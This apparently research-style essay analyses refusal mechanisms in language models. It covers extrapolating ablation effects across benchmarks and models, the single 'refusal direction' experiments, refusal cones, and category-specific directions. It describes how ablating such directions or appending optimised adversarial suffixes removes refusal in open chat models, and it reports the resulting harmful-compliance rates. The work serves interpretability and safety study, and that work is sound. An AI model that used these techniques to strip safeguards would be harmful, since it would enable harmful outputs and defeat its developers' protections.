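$$\Delta_Q \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{Q(x_i)}{P(x_i)}\,t(x_i)$$

so that prompts typical of the target count for more. Lin and colleagues estimate the ratio either by training a classifier to distinguish source texts from target texts, or by using GPT-3 to compute how probable each text is under a description of each source. Their version of overlap is that any text that can occur in the target must also be possible in the source.

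Lin and colleagues checked both methods on three datasets where they already knew the target's average response. The classifier method had a smaller error than a simple baseline on all three. The GPT-3 method did best on one dataset, but on hate-speech comments its error was 0.943, compared with 0.351 for the baseline and 0.257 for the classifier. They could not have known which weights to trust without the target data.

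### A worked example

Suppose an ablation lowers a model's refusal rate by 80 percentage points on direct harmful requests and by 20 points on harmful requests framed as fiction. These numbers are invented. One benchmark contains 90% direct requests and 10% fictional ones, and a second contains 30% direct requests and 70% fictional ones. The two benchmark effects, written as drops in refusal, are

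$$0.9 \times 80 + 0.1 \times 20 = 74 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.3 \times 80 + 0.7 \times 20 = 38$$

For each type of request, the ablation works equally well in both benchmarks. A researcher who reported only the 74 points might mistake the second result for a failed replication, but could have predicted the 38 points from the separate effects for direct and fictional requests, without running the second benchmark.

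Averaging the two results gives 56 points, which is correct only for a population in which 60% of requests are direct. In *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, Pearl (2012) makes a similar criticism of meta-analysis, which pools many studies into one estimate. He describes it as "averaging apples and oranges to infer properties of bananas".

The prediction of 38 points is less certain than the result it comes from. Suppose the first benchmark has 100 prompts, and that the ablation either turns a refusal into a non-refusal or changes nothing. Only ten of the prompts are fictional, and the ablation changes the outcome on two of them. Those ten have 10% of the weight in the original result but 70% in the prediction, so the standard error rises from 4 points to about 9. If the ablation had changed the outcome on one more fictional prompt, the prediction would have been 45 points.

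Reweighting fails if the target contains a type of request that the source lacks. Suppose a third benchmark has 30% direct requests, 50% fictional ones and 20% written in a simple cipher. The direct and fictional requests contribute $0.3 \times 80 + 0.5 \times 20 = 34$ points. The ciphered requests could contribute anything from −20 to 20 points, because the ablation might make the model refuse all of them, none of them, or any share in between. The overall drop could be anywhere from 14 to 54 points. Testing more direct and fictional requests would not narrow this range. The researcher must test some ciphered requests or have a good reason to expect the model to process them like one of the other types.

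### How a mechanism hypothesis suggests features

A hypothesis about mechanism can justify grouping prompts one way rather than another. In the earlier toy model with two routes to refusal, switching off route A, which responds to openly dangerous words, had an effect of −0.30 because 30 of the 100 prompts activated only A. If 65 of the 100 prompts in a new benchmark activate only A, the effect there will be −0.65. A researcher who can measure both routes can count these prompts during unmodified runs and predict the effect before intervening on any of them.

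A different grouping might fit the original benchmark just as well. If all 30 prompts that activated only A were about weapons, and no others were, grouping by topic would explain the results perfectly. But it would give the wrong prediction for a new benchmark whose weapons requests used milder words. Topic would be like language skill in the two-city example, which tracked the real cause in one population but not in another. One correct prediction is therefore weak evidence for a mechanism, because a different grouping might have predicted the same result. A better test uses prompts for which the competing groupings predict different effects.

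A researcher can also use an activation as $Z$. The component along a refusal direction in an unmodified run does not depend on the intervention, so the ordinary transport formula can apply. If the component is measured after the ablation, the ablation can change it, just as a drug can lower a patient's cholesterol. Pearl and Bareinboim show that the weights must then be the frequencies of each value of $Z$ under treatment in the target population. Unmodified runs do not provide those frequencies, and a researcher who performs the ablation on the target prompts to get them could record the refusals directly.

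### Changing the model

Everything so far depends on $t$ staying the same. A different system prompt or scorer can change it, and a different model almost certainly will. In a selection diagram for two models, $S$ points directly to the output because the function from prompt and intervention to output differs between them, and no set of prompt features can block that arrow.

Suppose a second model processes direct requests differently, so the same procedure lowers refusal of those requests by only 10 points. It still lowers refusal of fictional requests by 20 points.

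| Model | 90% direct, 10% fiction | 30% direct, 70% fiction |
|---|---:|---:|
| First model (80 direct, 20 fiction) | 74 | 38 |
| Second model (10 direct, 20 fiction) | 11 | 17 |

If the researcher used the first model's group effects to predict the effect in the second model on the first benchmark, the prediction would be off by 63 points, even with the right mix of prompts. The first benchmark shows the larger effect in the first model and the smaller effect in the second. The two models might refuse the same prompts before the ablation, so the researcher might not detect the problem by comparing their ordinary refusal rates.

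It is also unclear what it means for two models to share a mechanism. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways parts of different models could correspond. They could perform the same function, emerge at the same point in training, sit at a similar depth, relate to other parts in the same way, or occupy a similar region of weight or activation space. For a refusal direction, a match in function might mean only that removing the direction reduces refusal in both models.

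Models can correspond in one of these ways but not in another. Trott compared nine training runs of each of four sizes of the Pythia language model, with runs of the same size differing only in their random starting point. The study examined attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention step) that attend to the immediately preceding token. In all four sizes, these heads tended to appear after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens, but their positions in the network varied much more. Trott measured what the heads attended to rather than intervening on them, and notes that this is not enough to establish their function. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which compared small networks trained on mathematical group operations, likewise found that reverse engineering one network was not enough to understand the behaviour in general.

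### The extrapolator's circle

A researcher who wants to extend a result to a second model needs evidence that the second model works in a similar way. But if they knew exactly how the second model worked, they would not need the result from the first. Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). One response, which Steel calls simple induction, is to assume that results carry over unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of the book, Trott points out that this assumption would make extrapolation easiest to justify when people know the least.

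Steel's solution is comparative process tracing. The researcher works out the mechanism in the source population, then compares it with the mechanism in the target population only at the stages where an important difference is likely. Later stages are the most useful to compare, especially a bottleneck through which any effect on the outcome has to pass. If the cause also affects the bottleneck in the target, any differences further upstream have not blocked its effect.

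Steel's main example is aflatoxins, a group of mould toxins that cause cancer in rats but did not in studies of mice. People with more exposure had more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which can cause the disease as well, and deliberately exposing people to the toxins would have been unethical. Scientists instead compared how rats, mice and humans process the toxins. The first phase was similar in all three species, but in the second, mice detoxified the product very effectively, whereas rats and humans did not. Scientists could therefore conclude that rats were the better guide to humans without tracing the whole process in people.

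In a language model, a natural stage to compare is the residual stream at the last template token, after the last layer. Any effect of the request on the first token of the answer has to pass through it. Later tokens can bypass it by using attention to get information directly from the request. A match at this stage would therefore be better evidence about whether two models begin with an apology for the same reason than about whether they go on to give harmful help.

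Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, distinguishes populations that differ in their mix of cases, in the strength of the same causal relationships, or in their causal structure. Reweighting the results to match the new population's mix of cases deals only with the first difference. Extra teaching might increase the effect of schooling where it helps students review their lessons, but reduce it where other students stigmatise those who need help. Counting the students who receive extra teaching would not reveal this difference.

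Khosrowi also argues that comparative process tracing works better for explaining effects that have already happened than for predicting new ones. In the aflatoxin case, people had already eaten the toxins and some had developed cancer. But suppose a government wants to know whether free bed nets would reduce malaria in a region that has never had them. People in some places have used such nets for fishing, and existing data from the region cannot show whether people there would do the same. Activation edits raise the same difficulty, because an unmodified run never has the component along a direction set to zero at every layer and position. Observing a second model's ordinary behaviour therefore does not show how its later layers would respond to the edit.

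Even where Steel's method succeeds, it establishes only that the cause has some effect in the target. It could support the claim that ablation reduces refusal in the second model, but not show whether refusal drops by 80 points or 10. Khosrowi also notes that the philosopher Julian Reiss doubts whether the aflatoxin research escaped the circle.

Steel warns that an intervention can change the causal structure it acts on. An irrigation project in a Malaysian village allowed farmers to grow two rice crops a year instead of one. Landowners then had to harvest quickly, so they rented machines and stopped hiring poorer villagers, which broke up long-standing arrangements between rich and poor. An ablation that turns on a backup route, as in the second toy model, also changes the causal structure, so a prediction based on even a complete account of the components active in the unmodified model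 would be wrong.

The circle matters less when a researcher has the second model's weights and the relevant prompts, because running the ablation on that model is usually easy. Researchers need to extrapolate to prompts that don't exist yet, models whose weights are secret, and models that haven't been trained. When some access is possible, a partial test may help. Khosrowi suggests testing the insecticide on mosquitoes from the target region before distributing any nets. The equivalent for a language model would be to patch a single late activation and check whether it affects refusal as it did in the first model.

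### Transport methods in research on language models

Three searches of arXiv for a selection diagram of an intervention on a language model returned none, although one may exist elsewhere. This fits Joshi and colleagues' assessment that interpretability research has largely not adopted the tools of transportability. They list as an open question whether those tools could predict, before anyone edits a model, which prompts the edit will work on. Other areas of machine learning do use selection diagrams. *Transfer Learning in Latent Contextual Bandits with Covariate Shift Through Causal Transportability* (2025) has one for contextual bandits, programs that learn which action to take in each situation.

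Some researchers test transfer in language models without drawing a diagram. In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) study decision problems with the same payoffs but different presentations. They fit an interpretable model of a language model's choices in several of these settings, use it to predict the choices in another, and compare its accuracy with that of a model trained directly on the new setting. A researcher could do the same with interventions by fitting $t(x)$ to prompt features on several benchmarks and using it to predict the effect on a held-out benchmark.

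*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tests more directly whether a scoring method transfers. The method uses cheap scores to predict the ratings of a more expensive judge, here GPT-5. For each new system, the test checks whether the average difference between the real and predicted ratings is zero. On 4,961 prompts, the predictions transferred to three variants of the original system. They failed for a system designed to be unhelpful, whose ratings were on average 0.31 lower than predicted. A scorer that works well on ordinary outputs needs a similar check on an ablated model's outputs before anyone relies on it to measure $t(x)$.

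The same kind of test could check a prediction about an intervention. In the worked example, a researcher could predict the drop of 38 points, then run the ablation on 50 randomly chosen prompts from the second benchmark and compare. If the predictions for individual prompts are as noisy as in the example, this test would usually detect an average error of more than about 11 points in either direction, using a 95% margin. But errors in different groups can cancel. If the true effects were 45 points on direct requests and 35 on fictional ones, instead of 80 and 20, the second benchmark would still show a drop of 38 points, but the 90/10 mix would show a drop of 44 instead of 74.

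## Removing a single direction stops refusal: the 2024 experiments

Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction after searching for a refusal circuit, meaning a subset of a model's components that together carry out refusal. In their April 2024 preview of the paper *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, they explain that activation patching and similar methods gave them the rough outline of a circuit but little insight into refusal. They then tried a simpler hypothesis, that many different harmful requests produce the same intermediate feature in the residual stream and the model refuses whenever that feature is present. If so, erasing the feature should stop refusal, and adding it should cause refusal.

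They tested both predictions on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families. They used a separate vector for each model, so the "single direction" in the title means one direction per model. The 13 vectors may have nothing in common except their effect.

### How they chose each vector

The harmful instructions came from four existing collections, including HarmBench, and the harmless ones from Alpaca. Arditi and colleagues filtered the prompts by whether the model refused them without any intervention. This filtering made harm and refusal coincide in the data even more closely than they usually do, which makes it harder to tell whether a vector tracks harm or refusal.

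To compare candidates quickly, they looked only at the first token of the answer. For each model they listed tokens that typically open a refusal, such as "I", and added up the probabilities of those tokens to get $P$. The score for a prompt was

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}$$

which is above 0 when the model is more likely than not to open with one of them. They used this score in the selection rule described earlier, with exact thresholds. Adding the vector had to bring the average score on harmless prompts above 0. Ablating it could change the next-token probabilities on harmless prompts only slightly (a KL divergence, a measure of how far two distributions differ, below 0.1). And it had to come from the first 80% of the layers.

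The last condition rules out a trivial way to lower the score. Near the output, a researcher could block the direction that produces the word "I", which would change how the model phrases its answers but not whether it refuses.

The chosen vectors came from different depths, such as layer 21 of 80 in Llama-2 70B and layer 62 of 80 in Qwen 72B. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) applied the same filters to twelve models, and a candidate from one fixed layer and position passed in only five. The same procedure can be used for every model, but it has to be rerun on each one to find the vector.

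### Refusal, safety and general ability

On the 100 harmful JailbreakBench requests, the unmodified models refused nearly everything, and ablation sharply reduced both refusal and safety scores. In Llama-3 8B, the share of outputs containing a refusal phrase fell from about 95% to 1%, and the share that Llama Guard 2 labelled safe fell from about 97% to 15%. The drop in the safety score shows that the model had not merely stopped apologising or started producing noise. On these figures, though, roughly 14 or more outputs contained no refusal phrase but were still labelled safe.

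Arditi and colleagues removed overlapping prompts from their training and validation sets, so these requests were new to the procedure. They were still fairly similar to the prompts in those sets, because JailbreakBench takes some of its behaviours from the same collections and most of its items are short, direct requests in English. The result is good evidence about new prompts of a similar kind.

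To test the opposite effect, Arditi and colleagues added each model's vector while the model responded to 100 harmless Alpaca instructions, and the models began to refuse them. In an example from the preview, Gemma 7B declined to list five books about machine learning, saying it would be unethical and potentially harmful.

Ablation might reduce refusal because removing any direction disturbs the model. Arditi and colleagues reported no test with random directions, but *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) reports one on newer models. Ablating up to ten random directions left the refusal rates of Qwen3 8B and 14B unchanged. But in the much smaller Qwen3 1.7B, ablating random directions raised the rate of successful attacks from 0.22 to 0.45. Ablating the difference-in-means direction raised it from 0.20 to 0.80, so a substantial part of the effect in that model might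 come from disturbance alone.

Arditi and colleagues also checked whether the models kept their other abilities. They used a permanent version of the ablation, which is mathematically equivalent to removing the direction during each run, and reported results for the largest model in each family. Scores on MMLU (exam questions on many subjects), ARC (school science) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, fell in all five models. The biggest fall was in Yi 34B, from 55.4% to 51.9%, and the smallest was in Llama-2 70B, from 52.8% to 51.8%.

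Each of these drops is small, but their consistency suggests a real effect. Arditi and colleagues note that TruthfulQA covers misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss. They add that other researchers saw a similar drop after removing safeguards by fine-tuning. If they are right, the edit also changes answers to questions that resemble the ones a model would refuse.

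Tests like these mostly score short answers for correctness, so they can miss damage to longer ones. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) measured coherence directly and found that directional ablation degraded it substantially. That finding comes from different experiments and doesn't overturn the scores above, but it limits what we can conclude from them about the quality of an ablated model's writing.

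### The same requests with and without a system prompt

Arditi and colleagues then tested the permanent version on 159 plain requests from HarmBench, using HarmBench's classifier to count harmful compliance. HarmBench's rules require each model's default system prompt, but anyone who holds a model's weights can leave it out, so they ran the test with and without it.

| Model after ablation | Harmful compliance with default system prompt | Without it |
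|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Leaving out the system prompt raised the number of successes from 36 to 127 for Llama-2 7B but lowered it from 126 to 119 for Qwen 7B. The Qwen difference is small enough that the choice of requests could explain it.

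These rates were measured after the ablation and don't subtract the unmodified model's compliance, but that makes little difference for Llama-2 7B. With its system prompt, the unmodified model complies with almost no plain HarmBench requests, so the ablation raises compliance by roughly 22 points. Its starting rate could be somewhat higher without a system prompt, but the unmodified models still refused nearly everything in the JailbreakBench runs, which also used no system prompt. Most of the gap between the rates with and without the system prompt must therefore come from a difference in the ablation's effect.

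Llama-2's default system prompt is long and contains instructions to avoid harmful content, while Qwen's states little more than that the model is a helpful assistant. Arditi and colleagues found that this difference in content does not by itself explain the result. The models must also differ in how they respond to such instructions, at least after the ablation.

In the terms used for transportability, the system prompt is part of the input $x$, so the two columns of the table are averages over two populations. These populations contain the same 159 requests but have no complete input in common. Grouping the requests by topic, length or wording would not help predict one column from the other, because the requests are the same in both. Arditi and colleagues had selected and tested their vectors on templates without a system prompt, so they could not have predicted from the earlier results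 how large the effect on Llama-2 would be with one.

Llama-2's system prompt might protect the ablated model by raising its willingness to refuse through some route other than the ablated direction. This is only a conjecture, based on *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), which compared system prompts while keeping the user's request fixed. The system prompts changed how willing models were to refuse more than how well models told safe requests from unsafe ones. Such instructions don't protect every ablated model. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, ablating one direction suppressed refusal of harmful requests whether or not the prompt contained an instruction to refuse them.

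### What choosing a vector by its effect does to the inference

With 160 candidates and 32 validation prompts, some vectors could look effective by luck. If none had any real effect and each had a 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass is $1 - 0.99^{160}$, or about 80%. But a vector that passed by luck would fail on new prompts, and the selected vectors also worked on the 100 new requests from JailbreakBench. Luck in the selection is therefore not a serious threat to the benchmark claim.

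Selecting the best of several candidate directions doesn't weaken the claim that an effective direction exists, because one success is enough to prove it. Arditi and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof rather than a careful study of how best to extract the direction.

A large effect does not by itself show that the model normally uses the chosen vector. The procedure selects for control over refusal, so it will favor a vector with a stronger effect over one that the model actually uses to refuse. Suppose the model uses one candidate, but ablating it lowers refusal by only 60 points because a second route produces the remaining refusals. Another candidate plays no part in ordinary refusals, but ablating it disrupts later layers that both routes need and lowers refusal by 90 points. The procedure would choose the second. The limit on how much ablation can change the model's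 output on harmless prompts offers some protection, but not if those later layers matter only when the model is about to refuse.

In the preview of their work, Arditi and colleagues chose each vector only for its ability to stop refusal, so its ability to cause refusal was a separate prediction that could have failed. In the final paper, they considered only candidates that passed a test of causing refusal. The Alpaca results still show that this ability extends to new prompts, but they are no longer an independent check on the choice of vector. In this respect, the preview's design provides better evidence for a claim about mechanism.

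The first-token score also assumes that refusals begin differently from other answers, but "I can do that" and "I can't do that" begin with the same token. *COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by selecting vectors using the model's internal activations instead of its output. It scores a vector highly if ablating it makes the activations on harmful prompts resemble those on harmless prompts, and adding it does the reverse. Across eight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, this method steered about as well as the original, so finding an effective direction doesn't depend on searching for particular refusal words. But *COSMIC* still selects vectors by the effects of intervening, so a direction that the model doesn't normally use could pass this test too.

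### "Necessary and sufficient"

Arditi and colleagues write that the direction is "both necessary and sufficient for refusal". They infer necessity from ablating the direction and sufficiency from adding it. Neuroscientists use the words similarly. *Advancements in the Quest to Map, Monitor, and Manipulate Neural Circuitry* explains that they inhibit a brain circuit to learn whether it is necessary for a behaviour and activate it to learn whether it is sufficient, although redundant circuits make both results harder to interpret.

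Calling something necessary or sufficient means little without specifying the conditions. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* gives the example of the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus. Researchers had argued in several studies that animals can retrieve memories without it, which might have discouraged anyone from testing whether activating it is enough to bring a memory back. The review concludes that such studies show that a brain area is dispensable only "given a defined set of conditions".

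In a template with no system prompt, Llama-3 8B almost never refused direct harmful requests after the ablation, so the direction can fairly be called "necessary" for refusal under those conditions. With its system prompt in place, the ablated Llama-2 7B failed to give harmful help on 123 of the 159 requests. Its component along the direction was zero at every layer and position, so any refusals among the 123 occurred without the direction.

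The published rate does not separate refusals from answers that were harmless or garbled for some other reason. But the same ablated model complied with 127 of the requests without the system prompt, so it could answer most of them. Many of the 123 were therefore probably refusals, and if so, this direction is not necessary for refusal in Llama-2 7B. Removing a different direction, computed with the system prompt present, might still have eliminated those refusals.

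The word "sufficient" also needs qualifying. Arditi and colleagues added the vector at every token, including those in the request and the model's answer. This reproduces the normal average for harmful requests at the position where they computed the vector, but at other positions it may push the component well outside its usual range. The experiment shows that a strong signal added across the whole text is enough to cause refusal when the rest of the model is working. It does not show whether the smaller, more local signal in an ordinary run would be enough.

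### From control to mechanism

The experiments establish the benchmark claim in all 13 models. They also support a control claim for direct requests with no system prompt and, in the Qwen models, for direct requests with the default system prompt as well. Later work extends these results to some newer models, including several that reason before answering (*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, 2025). The method has also spread widely outside research. A supervisor of the project later counted about 5,000 models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face whose names refer to an adaptation of it.

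The preview also says that the jailbreak "validates our interpretability results", which is only partly true. The hypothesis of a single refusal feature correctly predicted both experimental results, which counts in its favour. But a direction that can be used to change refusal without mediating it would produce the same results. *Toward Standardized Guidelines for Investigating Neural Circuit Control of Behavior* warns neuroscientists against this kind of inference, calling it the "fallacy of the converse". Manipulating a circuit that controls aggression will alter aggressive behaviour, but altering aggressive behaviour by manipulating a circuit does not prove that the circuit controls aggression.

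The best evidence for the mediator claim comes from a smaller experiment that didn't edit the activations. Arditi and colleagues took harmful requests that Qwen 1.8B refused and appended an adversarial suffix, a string of text that a search program had optimised to defeat refusal. The suffix reduced the component along the refusal direction to nearly the level of harmless requests, while a random suffix of the same length left it high. The component and the refusal changed together while the request stayed the same, as expected if the model uses that component to produce refusal. However, a suffix can also change many other activations, and Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one model and one suffix.

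To check whether zeroing the component does damage, a researcher can give it its normal harmless value instead. Siu and colleagues describe an existing method, affine concept editing, that does this in one layer. With $\mu_S$ for the average activation on harmless prompts, and no added steering, the edit is

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top}x + \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top}\mu_S$$

In the earlier two-dimensional example, harmless prompts have an average component of 2. Setting the component to that average would change the activation $(10, 5)$ to $(5.2, -1.4)$, whereas ablation gives $(4, -3)$, with a component of 0. If a model's harmless prompts already have components near zero, the two edits are almost the same, so the original ablation results are stronger evidence.

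Arditi and colleagues do not claim that the direction represents any particular concept. They say it might represent harm or danger, or nothing that people would recognise as a concept.

The general-mechanism claim, which a reader could easily take from the title, has the least support. The harmful prompts in the main experiments were all requests that models refuse on safety grounds, but models also refuse requests that are too vague or beyond their abilities. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 groups of refusals and found that the directions differed by category and that ablation left several components of refusal in place. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* found that directions taken from safety refusals did little to suppress other kinds of refusal.

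## Different directions that lower refusal by similar amounts

Arditi and colleagues looked for refusal directions only among differences between average activations. Wollschläger and colleagues searched the whole activation space of models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 families and found many other directions that worked about as well. They conclude that "multiple distinct mechanisms drive refusal behavior". Their experiments are good evidence that the directions exist, but the conclusion about mechanisms needs further argument.

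### Searching by gradient descent

The search starts from a random vector and uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the vector to reduce a penalty called the loss. The model's weights stay fixed. The loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ablation}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{addition}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

The ablation term is low if ablating the vector makes the model likely to give a chosen harmful answer to a harmful request. The addition term is low if adding the vector makes the model likely to give a chosen refusal to a harmless request. The retain term is low if ablating the vector barely changes the model's predictions on harmless requests.

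Wollschläger and colleagues generated the first 30 tokens of each chosen harmful answer by ablating the original difference-in-means direction, and generated the chosen refusals by adding it. A new vector therefore does well if it makes the model write what it writes under the corresponding original intervention.

Two directions can have almost the same effect on a benchmark and still change different things in the model. On JailbreakBench, scored by a StrongREJECT judge, ablating the new direction succeeded 79.9% of the time in Gemma 2 2B, compared with 78.6% for the original. In Qwen2.5 14B, the figures were 75.7% and 76.2%. The new directions did less damage elsewhere. Gemma 2 9B's TruthfulQA score fell from 61.1% to 56.7% with the new direction and to 52.8% with the original.

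### Refusal cones

Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for whole regions of directions that work. They define a cone of dimension $N$ using $N$ perpendicular basis vectors of length one. It contains every nonzero vector of the form

$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \geq 0$$

A two-dimensional cone is a quarter of a plane. To find cones in which every direction controls refusal, they minimised the same loss on the basis vectors and on random vectors between them. They then tested each cone by ablating 256 random vectors from it, one at a time. They found refusal cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, but the least effective vectors became less effective as the dimension rose. In the Qwen2.5 family, this decline began at lower dimensions in smaller models.

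Different vectors from the same cone also seem to work on somewhat different prompts. In Gemma 2 2B, trying a few vectors from a four-dimensional cone and keeping the best result for each prompt worked better than sampling the same number of responses with a single direction. With more attempts, most of the success came from the randomness of sampling.

A model can have a refusal cone even if it decides whether to refuse from a single number. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the average activation was $(5, 5)$ on harmful requests and $(2, 1)$ on harmless ones. Suppose that later layers add the two coordinates and the model refuses if the sum is above 6. The sum is 10 for the harmful average and 3 for the harmless one. Ablating $(1, 0)$ changes the harmful average to $(0, 5)$, and ablating $(0, 1)$ changes it to $(5, 0)$, so either one lowers the sum to 5 and stops the refusal. Ablating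 $(0.6, 0.8)$ gives $(0.8, -0.6)$, with a sum of 0.2. Ablating any other vector with no negative coordinates would also lower the sum to 5 or less, so the whole quarter-plane is a refusal cone.

If the harmful average instead spread its total of 10 equally over five coordinates, ablating one of them would leave a sum of 8, and the model would still refuse, while ablating a vector that points equally along all five would leave 0. A single sum would therefore produce a cone that is weakest at its edges. Consistent with this, Wollschläger and colleagues found that the basis vectors, which form the edges, tended to degrade first.

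### Perpendicular and independent directions

Ablating one of two perpendicular directions does not immediately change an activation's component along the other. But later layers take the changed activation as input, so they may add less along the second direction. To test this, Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the original one. They ran Gemma 2 2B on 128 harmful instructions and used cosine similarity to measure how closely its activations aligned with each direction. Ablating either direction reduced alignment with the other in later layers, so perpendicular directions can belong to the same chain of computation.

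They therefore define a stricter condition, representational independence. Directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ satisfy it if, at every layer $l$ under study,

$$\cos(x^{(l)}, \lambda) = \cos(x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(\mu)}, \lambda) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(x^{(l)}, \mu) = \cos(x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(\lambda)}, \mu)$$

where $x^{(l)}_{\text{abl}(\mu)}$ is the activation when $\mu$ is absent from that layer and all earlier ones. In other words, ablating either direction leaves the other as strongly present as before. A fourth term in the loss penalised departures from this condition in the first 90% of the layers, so the directions that the search found satisfy it only approximately.

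The search produced several directions, each independent of the original and of the ones before it. Each worked better than a random vector, although later ones were less effective. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating the directions together worked better with each one added, and ablating four or more worked better than ablating the original direction. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not produce a similar improvement.

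Wollschläger and colleagues take the improvement as evidence that the directions capture different aspects of refusal. It does suggest that the directions are not copies of one another. But the effect also grows with each ablation in the five-coordinate example, which has only one decision: ablating one coordinate after another lowers the sum from 10 to 8, 6 and 4. If two directions are representationally independent, neither changes the other, but both could still change a third quantity in a later layer.

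Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that optimising every direction for the same targets may have limited their ability to find fully distinct mechanisms. The directions could be several ways of controlling one process.

They also tested whether ordinary text can affect the first independent direction. They trained adversarial suffixes both to make Gemma 2 2B comply and to suppress that direction. The suffixes suppressed it and jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as ablating the direction did. But because the training rewarded both outcomes, the result does not show that suppressing the direction caused the compliance.

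### Eleven kinds of refusal

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* divides refusals into eleven categories by reason. Seven cover hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics, unqualified professional advice, two general sets of unsafe requests, and needless refusals of safe requests. The other four cover requests that a model cannot properly answer: incomplete requests, questions with no determinate answer, tasks beyond the model's abilities, and requests that treat the model as a person. For each category, the researchers computed a difference in means from 32 prompts that call for a refusal and 32 benign ones.

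In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between the directions for two categories ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. The directions for hate speech and help with crimes were the most similar. Repeated samples from a single category gave directions with an average similarity above 0.95, so sampling noise does not explain the differences.

Steering with any of the eleven directions nevertheless produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing benign ones. At the strength used for the main results, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 92% of harmful prompts and 93% of benign ones. When a model refuses nearly everything, the directions have little room to differ, so the results at lower strengths are more informative:

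| Direction added to Gemma 2 9B | Strength | Harmful prompts refused | Benign prompts refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Help with crimes | 30 | 98% | 66% |
| Treating the model as a person | 30 | 95% | 38% |
| Treating the model as a person | 60 | 100% | 66% |

At the same strength, the two directions have clearly different effects, but doubling the strength of the second gives almost the same trade-off as the first. We would expect this if both directions act on a shared process and the first has a larger effect on it at the same strength.

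The directions also affected the wording of refusals. In a test on 25 harmful prompts, all of Gemma's refusals cited its nature or limited abilities when the researchers steered it with the direction for requests that treat it as a person. When they used the direction for inappropriate topics, all of its refusals cited safety or ethics.

Ablation separated the categories more clearly. Ablating one safety direction in Gemma ended refusal on all 47 test prompts in each of three categories: hate speech, help with crimes and inappropriate topics. Gemma still refused 34% to 45% of the time on the four kinds of request that it could not properly answer. All eleven categories' directions could cause refusal, but in another test, ablating any one of them removed at most 14.1% of the refusals on 227 prompts that Gemma normally refused.

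These failures are weak evidence that each category has its own mechanism, because the choice of the 32 prompts evidently mattered a great deal. The direction for one of the general safety sets, computed from prompts in the WildGuardMix dataset, removed 1.8% of Gemma's refusals. Another direction, computed from a differently filtered sample of the same dataset, removed 75.8%.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports in its main text that a direction built from all eleven categories removed 69.5% to 87.1% of refusals in three models, and treats this as evidence of a shared core. According to the appendix, however, the 87.1% came from a direction built from WildGuardMix alone, and the figures for the other two models came from the best of five runs with specially filtered prompts. Directions built from the plain mixture of categories removed an average of only 35.0% to 45.8%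 of refusals.

Further evidence for a shared core comes from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The researchers ranked 16,384 features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered benign ones. At each of three layers, 878 to 893 of the top 1,000 features were the same in all eleven categories.

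That overlap may be partly artificial. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, used an autoencoder of this size on the same model, and on average only about 91 of its features were active at once. A list of 1,000 could therefore include many features that were inactive on every prompt, and software that broke ties in a fixed order would put the same ones on every list. The ten top-ranked features are more convincing evidence of overlap. The researchers found seven that recurred across different groups of prompts, alongside others specific to particular kinds of refusal.

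### When refusal becomes deflection

Khindkar and Povarova compared Gemma 2 9B's refusals of harmful requests with its responses to questions about itself, such as "What is your system prompt?" For each type of response, they found the 250 autoencoder features most associated with it and set them to zero at layer 20. They scored the outputs by phrase matching and had another language model classify each one as a formal refusal, a deflection (changing the subject or framing without openly refusing) or neither.

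| Prompts and condition | Formal refusal | Deflection | Neither | Refusal by phrase matching |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Questions about itself, before ablation | 65% | 35% | 0% | 100% |
| Questions about itself, after ablation | 40% | 50% | 10% | 35% |
| Harmful requests, before ablation | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Harmful requests, after ablation | 70% | 5% | 25% | 55% |

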